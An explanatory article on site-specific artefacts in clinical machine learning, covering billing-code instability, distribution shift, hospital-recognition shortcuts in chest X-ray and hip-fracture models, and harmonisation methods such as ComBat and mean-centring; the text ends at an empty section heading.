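# Site-specific artefacts in machine learning: when to remove them and when to use them as predictors

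## What a site-specific artefact is, and two ways to treat it

A site-specific artefact is a pattern in data that comes from how a particular place records or measures things rather than from the condition being predicted. Hospital data contain many of them. One hospital bills for a condition that another leaves uncoded, one ward orders a blood test for every patient while another orders it only when a doctor suspects a problem, and two scanners show the same tissue with different contrast. A machine-learning model trained on past records learns these patterns along with the signs of disease. They can make the model more accurate at the hospital that supplied the data and less accurate elsewhere, and researchers disagree about whether to remove them or use them as predictors.

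### A billing code before and after a rule change

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain illness. On admission, clerks attach a billing code to 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 well patients. Of the 170 patients with the code, 47% are ill, compared with 2.4% of the 830 without it, so the code is a useful predictor. Then the billing rule changes, and clerks attach the code to 450 of the 900 well patients. The illness is as common as before and the same 80 ill patients have the code, but they are now only 15% of the 530 patients with it. A model that still gives patients a 47% risk if they have the code and a 2.4% risk if they don't predicts about 261 ill patients, when there are 100.

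Here, a *site* is a place and a period in which one set of equipment, staff and rules produces the data, so the hospital before the rule change and the same hospital after it are two sites. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) defines the word in the same way, as a location in time and space. The artefact is the part of the link between code and illness that depends on the billing rule.

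The code is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for an unmeasured one because the two are correlated. Proxies are common and often harmless. A proxy becomes a *shortcut* when its relation to the outcome is unstable and a model relies on it instead of the signal its designers intended, such as a change in the blood or tissue. Reliance is the harder condition to establish. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* that a misleading correlation can exist in the data without the model using it. *Site decodability*, the ability to work out the hospital from the data or from the model's internal representation, is not enough to establish reliance either. Better evidence comes from changing the suspected cue while holding the medical content fixed, and checking whether the prediction changes.

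The formal definition of stability comes from Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*. Write X for a feature, Y for the outcome and E for the site (their "environment"). X is *stable* if Y is independent of E given X:

Y ⫫ E | X, or equivalently, P(Y | X, E) = P(Y | X).

A feature X is *stable* if, once you know its value, knowing the patient's site doesn't help you predict the outcome any better, and *unstable* otherwise. The billing code is unstable because P(ill | code) is 0.47 under one rule and 0.15 under the other. Stability is relative to a set of sites, so a feature that is stable across five hospitals may be unstable when a sixth is included.

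### Which part of the distribution shifted

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, distinguish cases of shift that need different corrections.

Sometimes only P(X), the mix of inputs, changes, and the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. If the invented hospital admitted more patients of the kind who receive the code, and 47% of coded patients were still ill, the old model would stay correct. Dockès and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that estimates tumour volume from CT images. Discarding noisy images changes which images are in the training set but not the relation between image and tumour. Under-recruiting patients who had a low dose of contrast agent distorts that relation, because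 the dose affects the image.

A change in P(Y) means that the outcome has become more or less common. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 patients are ill and the clerks still code 80% of the ill and 10% of the well. Now 240 of the 310 coded patients are ill, or 77%. By the formal definition the code is unstable here too, although recording habits have not changed. This case is comparatively easy to fix. As long as P(X | Y) stays the same, Bayes' rule can convert the old probabilities into new ones given the new prevalence.

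In the billing example, the shift in P(Y | X) is harder to correct. Prevalence stays at 10%, so correcting for it does nothing. P(X) also changes, because the share of patients with the code rises from 17% to 53%, but the harm comes from the change in what the code means. The modeller needs to know how often clerks now give the code to well patients, which requires either new labelled cases or someone who has read the new rule.

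### AUC, internal tests and external tests

Most studies in this field report one number, the AUC. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) explains it as the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In some fields 0.8 is considered high, while in harder ones 0.6 is.

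With the billing code as the only feature, the AUC is 0.85 before the rule change and 0.65 after it (counting ties as half). In the variant where 300 patients are ill, the AUC is still 0.85, although the predicted 47% risk for coded patients is badly wrong. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model can lose *calibration*, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies, without any fall in AUC.

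An *internal test* uses new data from the training sites, and an *external test* uses data from a site the model has not seen. Riley and colleagues insist that an external test apply the model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting. An internal test cannot expose site-specific artefacts. For example, a test on patients held back from the year before the rule change would give an AUC of 0.85 and no sign of a problem. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a systematic review of models for intensive care, found that AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on external data in the studies it could compare directly. The review lists coding standards, clinical workflows and differences between patients among the possible reasons. About two thirds of the studies it covered had run no external test.

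Passing one external test is limited evidence that a model will work at other sites. Dockès and colleagues note that separately collected datasets can share the same recruitment bias. Lasko and colleagues describe a common sequence in which developers add a second site's data to the training set and performance there recovers, but the model can be nearly random again at a third site. The problem goes back to the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which Homer Warner built in 1961 using local probabilities and which failed on outside data. Five years later, Bruce and Yarnall found similar failures across three sites and attributed them to differences in conditional probabilities such as P(Y | X).

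### Other reasons a model fails to travel

Lasko and colleagues list six sources of failure at new sites. They call four experimental because the model's builders can control them: overfitting, information leaks, mismatched variable definitions, and use of the model to answer the wrong question. The other two are inherent in how clinical data arise: differences in how common a disease's causes are, and site-specific processes. Artefacts come mainly from site-specific processes, which should be distinguished from the other sources because the remedies differ.

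*Random noise* is not a site-specific artefact. A clerk who occasionally codes the wrong patient makes the code less informative, but the mistakes follow no rule, and next month's data will contain about as many. Nor is *overfitting*, which happens when a model learns the accidents of one sample as if they were rules. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrated overfitting in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* with data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They fitted models with four real predictors and ten noise predictors, then scored each model on the data used to train it. In small samples the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while the large-sample value was 0.815. Testing on new patients from the same hospital reveals overfitting but not an artefact, because the artefact's pattern also holds for those patients.

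A *leak* is information that would not yet exist when the model makes its prediction. Billing codes are a well-known source of leaks because coders usually enter them after discharge, so the invented clerks enter theirs on admission. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital using only diagnosis codes from the same admission. On 422,534 admissions to one Boston hospital, the AUC reached 0.97 to 0.98. The strongest codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care. The team also reviewed 92 published models for same-admission outcomes and found that 37 used same-admission diagnosis codes. One code, for a superficial injury to the cornea, looks more like an artefact. It ranked 17th in importance in one model, and Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians who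 have time to document such an injury probably have a stable patient. That is a plausible guess, but this code too was final only after discharge.

*Mismatched definitions* are the closest to artefacts, since they also involve how data are recorded. Two hospitals may file equivalent laboratory tests under different identifiers, so a model that depends on the identifier treats them as different variables. The definition of the outcome can also differ. A sepsis model from the record-system vendor Epic did worse in an outside evaluation partly because the evaluators defined sepsis more carefully.

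The standard example of the *wrong question* is a 1997 model that predicted death from pneumonia. In the data, patients with asthma survived more often than others because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model correctly predicted how likely a patient was to survive with the usual inpatient care, but its users wanted to know who could safely go home.

*Real differences between populations* are the hardest to separate from artefacts, because both can make a feature unstable. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of shift. Population shift covers age, diet, habits and genetics. Acquisition shift covers scanner, resolution, contrast and protocol, and annotation shift covers the policy and experience of the people who label the images. Only the last two are artefacts in the sense used here.

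The relationship between predictors and an outcome can vary widely between sites even when they all take measurements the same way. In an example from outside medicine, *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) studied three large employers in Mexico whose workers all answered the same 42 questions through the same chatbot. Each firm's model used the answers to predict who would stay beyond 90 days. At its own firm, each model ranked a worker who stayed above one who left at least 85% of the time. At the other firms, the models did no better than chance. Some traits that raised predicted retention at one employer lowered it at another. Because the questionnaire was identical, the most likely explanation is that the jobs suit different people, and there is no recording habit to remove.

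### How the site gets into a prediction

Lasko and colleagues explain the inherent sources with a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Their letters differ from those above, with T for the site and E now for the effects of disease.

Z is the disease itself, which for a heart attack is the sudden death of heart muscle. Its causes, C, include a clot, a ruptured plaque and, further back, diet and genetics. Its effects, E, include chest pain, enzymes released into the blood, and death. This gives the chain C → Z → E, and the label to predict, Y, depends on Z. Clinicians rarely see any of this chain directly. The record holds observations, O, such as test results, images, medication lists, billing codes and notes. The selection variables, S, come between the chain and the record and represent decisions about what to observe and when.

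The site affects the data in three ways. It changes how common the causes are, because people in different places eat differently and take different medicines. It changes the decisions in S, because staff follow different routines. And it changes what ends up in O, through instruments, reagents and financial incentives. The *care process* is the set of routines that determine what staff measure, record and bill, and when. One consequence is *informative presence*. Doctors tend to order a test when they suspect an abnormal result, so the existence of a result gives information about the patient, whatever its value.

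A model normally estimates P(Y | O), the chance of the outcome given the record, and both disease and site affect O. When two things can each produce the same observation, learning about one changes the odds of the other. A billing code may be present because the patient is ill or because the rule is generous. Once you learn that the rule is generous, the chance of illness drops from 47% to 15%. So Y still depends on T after you know O, which fits the definition of an unstable feature. With enough data, a model can also estimate the site from the record without being given it. Lasko and colleagues mention clues such as the X-ray machine used, a test done at a weekend, and the identity of the doctor who ordered it.

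Conditioning on the causes and effects would shut the site out. In the diagram, T reaches the disease only by way of C, and everything else it does ends in the record:

Z, Y ⫫ T | C, E.

If you know that the artery is blocked and that the heart muscle has released its enzymes, you learn nothing more about the heart from the hospital's billing policy. But C and E are mostly hidden, so you have to estimate them from O, and a poor estimate will still be affected by the site.

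### Removing what is unstable, or keeping it

One policy is to remove whatever is unstable, so that the model works at sites its developers never saw. Developers can drop features, process the data so that sites differ less (*harmonisation*), or train the model so that its internal representation contains little information about the site. The best short reason for this policy is that biological relationships carry over to new sites, while nothing comparable keeps office routines such as billing habits the same. In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) expect the causal relation between a disease and its biological markers to hold across hospitals and devices.

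There is also a short proof, in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing which algorithm to run from measured features of a problem. Let h be the model's prediction, and let h̄ be the same prediction averaged over the shortcut, with the other features held fixed. If at the new site the shortcut says nothing about y beyond what the other features say, then

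E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The last term is the variation that the shortcut adds to the predictions. It is never negative, so relying on a shortcut that is no longer related to the outcome can increase error but never reduce it. According to the paper, unstable features often keep some valid information, and the proof applies only to the part that has lost its relation to the outcome.

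The billing code keeps some. After the rule change 15% of coded patients are ill, against 4.3% of the uncoded. Taking the squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened (1 for ill, 0 for well), and averaging over patients, gives these errors for the invented hospital:

| Model | Before the rule change | After the rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the code, predicts 10% for everyone | 0.090 | 0.090 |
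| Uses the code with the old risks | 0.062 | 0.141 |
| Uses the code with re-estimated risks | not applicable | 0.087 |

Ignoring the code is safe but much less accurate than using it under the old rule. Under the new rule, using the code with risks estimated under the old rule is worse than having no predictor at all, and re-estimating the risks gains very little because the code is now nearly useless. The model with the old risks still has a higher AUC, which measures ranking, than the model that ignores the code (0.65 against 0.5). Whether to remove or keep the code can therefore depend on whether users need a ranking or a probability.

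The other policy keeps unstable features to preserve local accuracy. Lasko and colleagues argue that removing any non-redundant information should reduce accuracy, and that nearly every observation in clinical records passes through some local process, so removing everything unstable may leave little. They add that clinicians routinely use information about these processes. A radiologist wants to know who ordered the film and why, and a pathologist asks what prompted the biopsy. If a model can infer the same things from its inputs, they see no reason it shouldn't use them.

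The comparison with clinicians is only partly persuasive. A radiologist can ask questions and will probably hear when the emergency department starts sending every patient for an X-ray, but a model with fixed weights won't adapt to the change. The comparison therefore supports using process information only where someone keeps the model up to date. Lasko and colleagues seem to accept this, since they propose splitting the model into a part that each site retrains and a part that all sites share. Others go further and question whether a hospital's model needs to work anywhere else.

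It is also hard to remove only the artefact. Dockès and colleagues trained models on 90,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict who smoked, and made the age mix differ between the training and test data. Subtracting the effect of age from the features made predictions worse in every configuration. Age is not an artefact, so this result is stronger evidence against careless removal than against removal in general. But they report that subtracting a site's average effect often makes predictions worse too, for the same reason. A hospital's identity can correlate with both its scanner settings and how sick its patients are, and Phuntsho and colleagues observe that forcing a model to disregard the hospital may discard the artefact, the medical information, or both.

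## Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

A widely cited argument for removing site-specific artefacts comes from a study of chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia and tested them on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The 158,323 frontal X-rays came from three US hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from Indiana. According to labels taken from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

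### A high score on pooled data

The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. These are their AUCs on images held back from training:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

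The jointly trained network scored 0.931 on pooled data, far above anything else in the table. But when tested on NIH or Mount Sinai data separately, it did about as well as the network trained only on that site's data.

Counting pairs explains the difference, because AUC is the share of pairs of one ill and one well patient that are ranked correctly, with ties counting as half. In the pooled test set, about 74% of these pairs match an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a well patient from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of them right without examining the lungs. In about 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, so the rule produces a tie. It ranks the remaining 1 or 2% incorrectly. The resulting AUC is 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran this rule and got 0.861.

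Recognising the hospital does not improve the AUC within a single hospital. A network that recognises Mount Sinai can raise the score of every Mount Sinai patient, but the AUC depends only on their order, which stays the same.

The table is good evidence that the pooled score of 0.931 was inflated, but the fall to 0.815 in Indiana gives little reason to think that training on two hospitals made the network worse at a third. The jointly trained network had a higher AUC in Indiana than either of the other networks, although the 95% interval, based on only 39 pneumonia cases, runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

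### Changing only the pneumonia rates

The table also doesn't show why the pooled score was so high. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older than NIH's. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labelling software counted an image as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Any of these differences might have affected the result, so Zech and colleagues set the pneumonia rates themselves and kept the other factors as constant as they could.

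The researchers drew five cohorts from the same two pools of patients. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 1,000 of the 20,000 (5%) had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women. Only the split of the pneumonia patients between the hospitals varied, from 990 at NIH and 10 at Mount Sinai to the reverse. The researchers trained a network on each cohort, then tested it on held-back patients from the two hospitals and on the Indiana images. The "hospital alone" column below gives the AUC of a rule that predicts pneumonia only from the patient's hospital, calculated by counting pairs as before.

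| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about equally well on the internal test data and on the Indiana data. Making the rates unequal raised the internal score above the Indiana score. The cohorts had the same size, sources and overall rate, so the imbalance caused the rise. The obvious way for a network to exploit such an imbalance is to detect which hospital each image came from. This comparison is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the first table.

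The evidence of harm in Indiana is weaker. The reported significance tests compare each network's internal score with its own Indiana score, and the five Indiana scores have wide, overlapping intervals (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest, 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort). Also, in the most unequal cohorts, 99% of the ill patients come from one hospital, so the network trains on less varied examples of pneumonia. That could lower its accuracy elsewhere even if it did not use the hospital to make predictions.

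### How an X-ray reveals where it was taken

A separate network, trained only to identify the hospital system, was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (over 99.9% each), and for 95.6% of Indiana images. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the cause is differences in acquisition, processing and file compression, which affect the whole image.

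A single hospital can also contain several sites, if a site is defined by its equipment and staff. Another network separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into those from inpatient wards and those from the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm, and the archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so even a model trained and used only at Mount Sinai could improve its predictions somewhat by recognising the department.

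### Adding a hospital can lower accuracy

A natural remedy is to train on data from more hospitals. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four public chest X-ray datasets from NIH, Stanford, a Boston hospital and a Spanish one. For each of nine labels, they trained one network on data from a single hospital and another on data from that hospital plus a second, then tested both networks on both hospitals. They scored each network by its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest of its four accuracies on ill and well patients at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though that hospital was one of the two used for testing.

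As in Zech's experiment, pooling data from hospital A, where disease is common, and hospital B, where it is rare, creates a link between hospital and disease. A network that predicts disease at A and health at B will be right about A's ill patients and B's well ones, and wrong about everyone else. Compton and colleagues used this to check whether networks relied on the hospital. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose among the patients such a rule gets right and fell among those it gets wrong. Real signs of disease shouldn't produce that pattern. But accuracy depends on a cut-off, and adding a hospital with little disease can lower predicted risks for all patients, so some of the losses may not come from a shortcut.

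For most diseases, the harm was greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the first. Discarding images until both hospitals had the same rate improved results in 45 of the 47 cases, but the balanced pair beat a single hospital in only 33 of them. Where adding a hospital had already helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it reduced the amount of data.

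### A hip-fracture model that depended on the scanner

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much of a model's accuracy came from the appearance of the bone. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture, and sorted the accompanying information into two groups. One covered the patient's age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls. The other covered the hospital process, including the scanner, the department, the date and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

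Models could predict all of these from the image to some degree. The AUC was 1.00 for predicting the scanner model and 0.79 for priority orders, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself. Hospital-process information predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any image, and adding the image did not raise it.

The team then built harder tests by matching each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that didn't, from a patient with a similar profile, so that the profile no longer predicted the fracture. With randomly chosen comparison images the AUC was 0.77, and matching on age and sex barely changed it (0.76). Matching on all the patient information lowered it to 0.67, and matching on hospital process as well lowered it to 0.52, which is no better than chance. These tests don't cleanly separate the effects of patient and hospital factors, because matching on symptoms also evened out the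 fracture rates on the two main scanners.

The model was weak, so the result may not generalise to better ones. Its classifier received each X-ray as ten summary numbers, derived from a network trained on everyday photographs, and the model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. Those numbers may have held little information about fractures. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same matching on a model from Adelaide, by Gale and colleagues, which first cropped the image to the hip joint and kept far more detail. Its AUC was 0.99 before and after matching. Badgeley's group had fewer variables to match on in this test, but the result suggests that a model with enough detail and enough fractures to learn from does not have to rely on clues about the scanner.

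These shortcuts can also mislead a doctor even when they are accurate. A radiologist who knows that the patient is old and has just fallen may add this to the model's score, unaware that the score already reflects it. In a simulation, combining the image score with patient information as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, while a model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86.

### Chest X-ray models at new hospitals in 2025 and 2026

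Recent external tests give conflicting results on how much accuracy chest X-ray models lose. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of the four datasets that Compton's team used, and found large losses. Their DenseNet-161, a standard image network, had an AUC of 0.921 at NIH and 0.516 at Stanford. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, also tested a DenseNet trained at NIH on Stanford data, and its average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. At two hospitals in Hanoi, its average AUC on the findings they could compare rose from 0.829 to 0.893.

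Labels are part of the explanation. Chapagai and colleagues tested against the consensus of several radiologists, whereas Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had extracted from reports. When two radiologists checked 120 of those Stanford labels, each agreed with only about half. A model can look worse at a new hospital because the labels there are wrong. But bad labels can't explain a fall to chance, since a DenseNet-161 trained at Stanford scored 0.848 against the same kind of label. Unstable training may have contributed. Rafferty and Rajan trained each design once per dataset, and the seven networks trained on the Boston data scored from 0.49 to 0.86 on the Spanish images, so any single figure is weak evidence.

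A commercial system had the smallest drop in performance. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Thai company Perceptra developed on 874,858 X-rays from one Bangkok hospital. Its mean AUC was 0.994 at that hospital and 0.970 across 13 hospitals. Radiologists had corrected the training labels, and the developers had left out portable X-rays, which removed one of the cues in Zech's data. All 13 hospitals are in Thailand, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would perform abroad.

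A model's cut-off for raising an alarm may fail at a new hospital even if the model still ranks patients well there. With cut-offs chosen at NIH, Chapagai's DenseNet detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH and under 1% at Stanford, although its AUC for the Stanford patients was above 0.82. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed this. Heatmaps of the image regions the network used were little help in detecting wrong predictions, improving the AUC for that task by at most 0.011 when added to the model's own confidence.

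### Recognising the hospital and relying on it

Classifiers can still easily be trained to recognise an image's source almost perfectly. Rafferty and Rajan's classifier named the right dataset for 98.5% of images, and Compton's team could identify which of four datasets an image came from 73% of the time using a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. These results show only that the cue is available. Compton and colleagues could identify the hospital from every disease network they trained, including the many that improved when they added data from a second hospital. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) found in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* that making the site harder to identify did not reliably improve pneumonia detection on an outside dataset.

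*DDxBasis* (2026), a paper on explaining medical image classifiers, offers a more direct test. The researchers took cues associated with a disease, such as whether the X-ray beam entered from the patient's front or back, and compared how well the model ranked patients when the cue pointed to the right answer and when it pointed to the wrong one. A model that ignores the cue should do about equally well both times. The AUCs differed by 0.225 for beam direction, so the ranking depended heavily on it. The gap for rotation of the film was 0.046, below the limit of 0.05 the researchers had set in advance. When they filled in the black corners that reveal a rotated film, the gap stayed about the same, at 0.051, which showed that the classifier was not relying on the corners. They could not run this second check on beam direction, because nobody can change it and keep the anatomy the same.

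Changing the X-ray machine can also make a model less accurate when the model hasn't learned to use the machine as a shortcut. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, trained a network to detect COVID-19 on 300 X-rays from one Fujifilm machine model at one Spanish hospital. Half the patients were ill, and the network could not use the machine to predict which ones, because the machine model was the same for all of them. At a second hospital with the same machine model, the AUC was 0.098 lower. It dropped another 0.091 on images from a Carestream machine there, and a further 0.146 on images from a General Electric machine, which left the network at about chance.

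The researchers attribute these losses mainly to how the General Electric detector converts X-ray exposure into brightness. This explanation is tentative, because the machine also processes its images differently and each test set had only 94 images. Still, equalising disease rates between hospitals, which closed the gap in Zech's experiment, would not have prevented the losses, because the network had not been trained on the other machines' images.

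## Scanner differences in medical images: what removing them gains and loses

Balancing disease rates doesn't help a model work on images from an unfamiliar scanner, so researchers have also developed ways to remove scanner differences from the image or from the *features*, the numbers a network computes from the image. These methods often make scanners harder to tell apart. Where researchers also tested the models at new sites, accuracy rarely improved much and sometimes fell.

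### How scanners and stains mark an image

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has dyed, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, which colour cell nuclei purple and most of the rest pink. Laboratories use different recipes, so the same tissue can come out darker or redder at one than at another. The optics, resolution, compression and software of the scanner that digitises the slide also affect the image. MRI has similar problems. Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, note that room temperature and electromagnetic noise can alter the images even when two scanners have the same manufacturer and settings.

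Ordinary hospital data mix these effects with differences between patients. To separate the two, researchers scan the same tissue several times. *SCORPION* (2025) introduced 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines. Another public set, PLISM, covers 46 kinds of human tissue, 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used PLISM to test seven pathology *foundation models*, large networks whose features other models can reuse. For each patch, the researchers looked for the closest match among 256 patches imaged under different conditions. The closest match was the same piece of tissue 75% to 98% of the time when only the scanner differed, and 56% to 83% when only the stain did. The stain comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of staining, because the differently stained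 slides come from adjacent slices and don't contain exactly the same cells.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) plotted the features of one slide recorded by several scanners. Each scanner's points formed a cloud of similar shape, shifted by a nearly constant amount. If the same is true of other slides, subtracting this shift should remove much of the scanner's effect.

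### Four ways to remove a site's mark

*Mean-centring* subtracts from each feature its average at the site that produced the image:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − μₛ, where μₛ = (1/Nₛ) Σ xⱼ.

Here xᵢ holds the features of image i, and the sum runs over all Nₛ images from the same site s. The method requires each image's site but not the patient's diagnosis.

Suppose one feature measures how dark the cell nuclei look. On scanner A it is 2 for well patients and 4 for ill ones. Scanner B adds 5 to every value, making them 7 and 9, so no single cut-off separates ill from well on both scanners. If half the patients on each scanner are ill, the means are 3 and 8. Centring subtracts each scanner's mean, which puts well patients at −1 and ill ones at 1 on both scanners, so a cut-off of 0 separates them.

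| | A, well | A, ill | B, well | B, ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw feature | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Centred, half of patients ill on both scanners | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Centred, 90% ill on A and 10% ill on B | −1.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 |

*ComBat*, which statisticians first developed for genetic data, also corrects the spread. For each feature it estimates a shift γₛ and a stretch δₛ at site s, and reverses both:

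x̃ = (x − α − βz − γₛ) / δₛ + α + βz.

The overall average is α, and βz is the part of the feature that known characteristics z, such as age, account for. ComBat removes that part before the correction and adds it back afterwards. If scanner B also doubled the contrast, well and ill tissue might measure 6 and 10 there. Centring alone would give −2 and 2, against −1 and 1 on scanner A, while ComBat would also rescale the values so that the scanners match. Estimates from a site with few images are noisy, so ComBat pulls each one towards the average of that site's estimates for other features. *Whitening* also evens out how features vary together.

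*Adversarial training* changes the network itself. A second classifier tries to identify the site from the network's features, and the network learns to minimise

L(disease) − λ L(site),

where each L is a prediction error and λ sets the weight of the second term. The minus sign rewards features from which the site is hard to identify. In practice, programmers reverse the sign of the site classifier's training signal at the point where it enters the main network. This method requires retraining, and the resulting features suit the task in the first term but not necessarily others.

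*Projection* starts from a simple linear classifier that predicts the site. The classifier relies on some direction w in the space of features, and the method deletes each image's component along it:

x̃ = x − (w·x)w, with w of length 1.

The projection method then trains a new site classifier on what remains, and repeats. Unlike centring, which shifts the features, projection deletes a dimension. In the invented example, nuclear darkness is the only feature that separates the scanners, so projection would delete it, along with the difference between ill and well patients.

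### When the patients differ as well

By default, all four methods treat any difference between sites as an artefact, including differences that come from the patients. In the last row of the table, 90% of scanner A's patients are ill and 10% of scanner B's are. The site means are now 3.8 and 7.2, and they differ because of both the scanners and the disease. With equal numbers of patients on each scanner, centring shrinks the average gap between ill and well patients from the true 2 to 0.72. If every patient on A were ill and every patient on B well, all the centred values would be 0.

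Leaving scanner differences in the data can be worse than removing them. With the 90% and 10% rates, the raw feature averages 4.5 in ill patients and 6.5 in well ones, the reverse of the true difference.

Nieto and colleagues measured the loss on real data. For each task they built one dataset in which the outcome depended heavily on the site and another in which every site had the same mix of outcomes. In the site-dependent dataset for predicting age from brain scans, they drew people from four sites in age ranges that didn't overlap. In the one for predicting sex, they used one site with 95% women and another with 5%. They ran ComBat without giving it the outcome.

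| Prediction | Outcome depends on site: raw | ComBat | Same mix at every site: raw | ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (average error in years) | 6.2 | 15.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Sex (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Dementia or mild impairment (AUC) | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Death of sepsis patients (AUC) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

With equal mixes, ComBat had almost no effect on accuracy. With unequal mixes, it removed much of the signal, and the age model predicted the average age for everyone. Some of the raw scores with unequal mixes are inflated because a model can use the site as a clue, as in Zech's pneumonia experiment, but that can't explain the whole loss. Models predicted sex from brain scans with an AUC of 0.92 when the site was no help, but only 0.70 after ComBat was applied with unequal mixes. The mixes in this experiment were extreme, so most real datasets should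 lose less.

A common fix is to include the outcome among the characteristics that ComBat preserves. But if the outcome is age, ComBat then needs a new patient's age to process the scan that a model will use to predict it. Nieto's team proposes processing each new scan once for every possible outcome and training a second model to combine the predictions. This cut the age error to 4.1 years without using the true ages. However, for death from sepsis, the method's AUC was 0.86 when the outcome depended on the hospital and 0.71 when it didn't, so the predictions may still have relied on differences between hospitals.

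A safer way to estimate the scanner's effect is to scan the same thing on both machines. Volunteers can travel between MRI centres, and laboratories can rescan slides. The offset of 5 in the example would then show whatever the patient mix. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* trained the seven foundation models this way, so that each gave the same piece of tissue similar features under different stains and scanners. In data from other hospitals, images with similar features then more often shared a tissue class rather than a hospital. The average AUC over 38 slide-classification tasks rose for every model, although the predicted probabilities became less reliable for several. Matched scans cost money, and few hospitals have them.

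### Stomach slides from five hospitals

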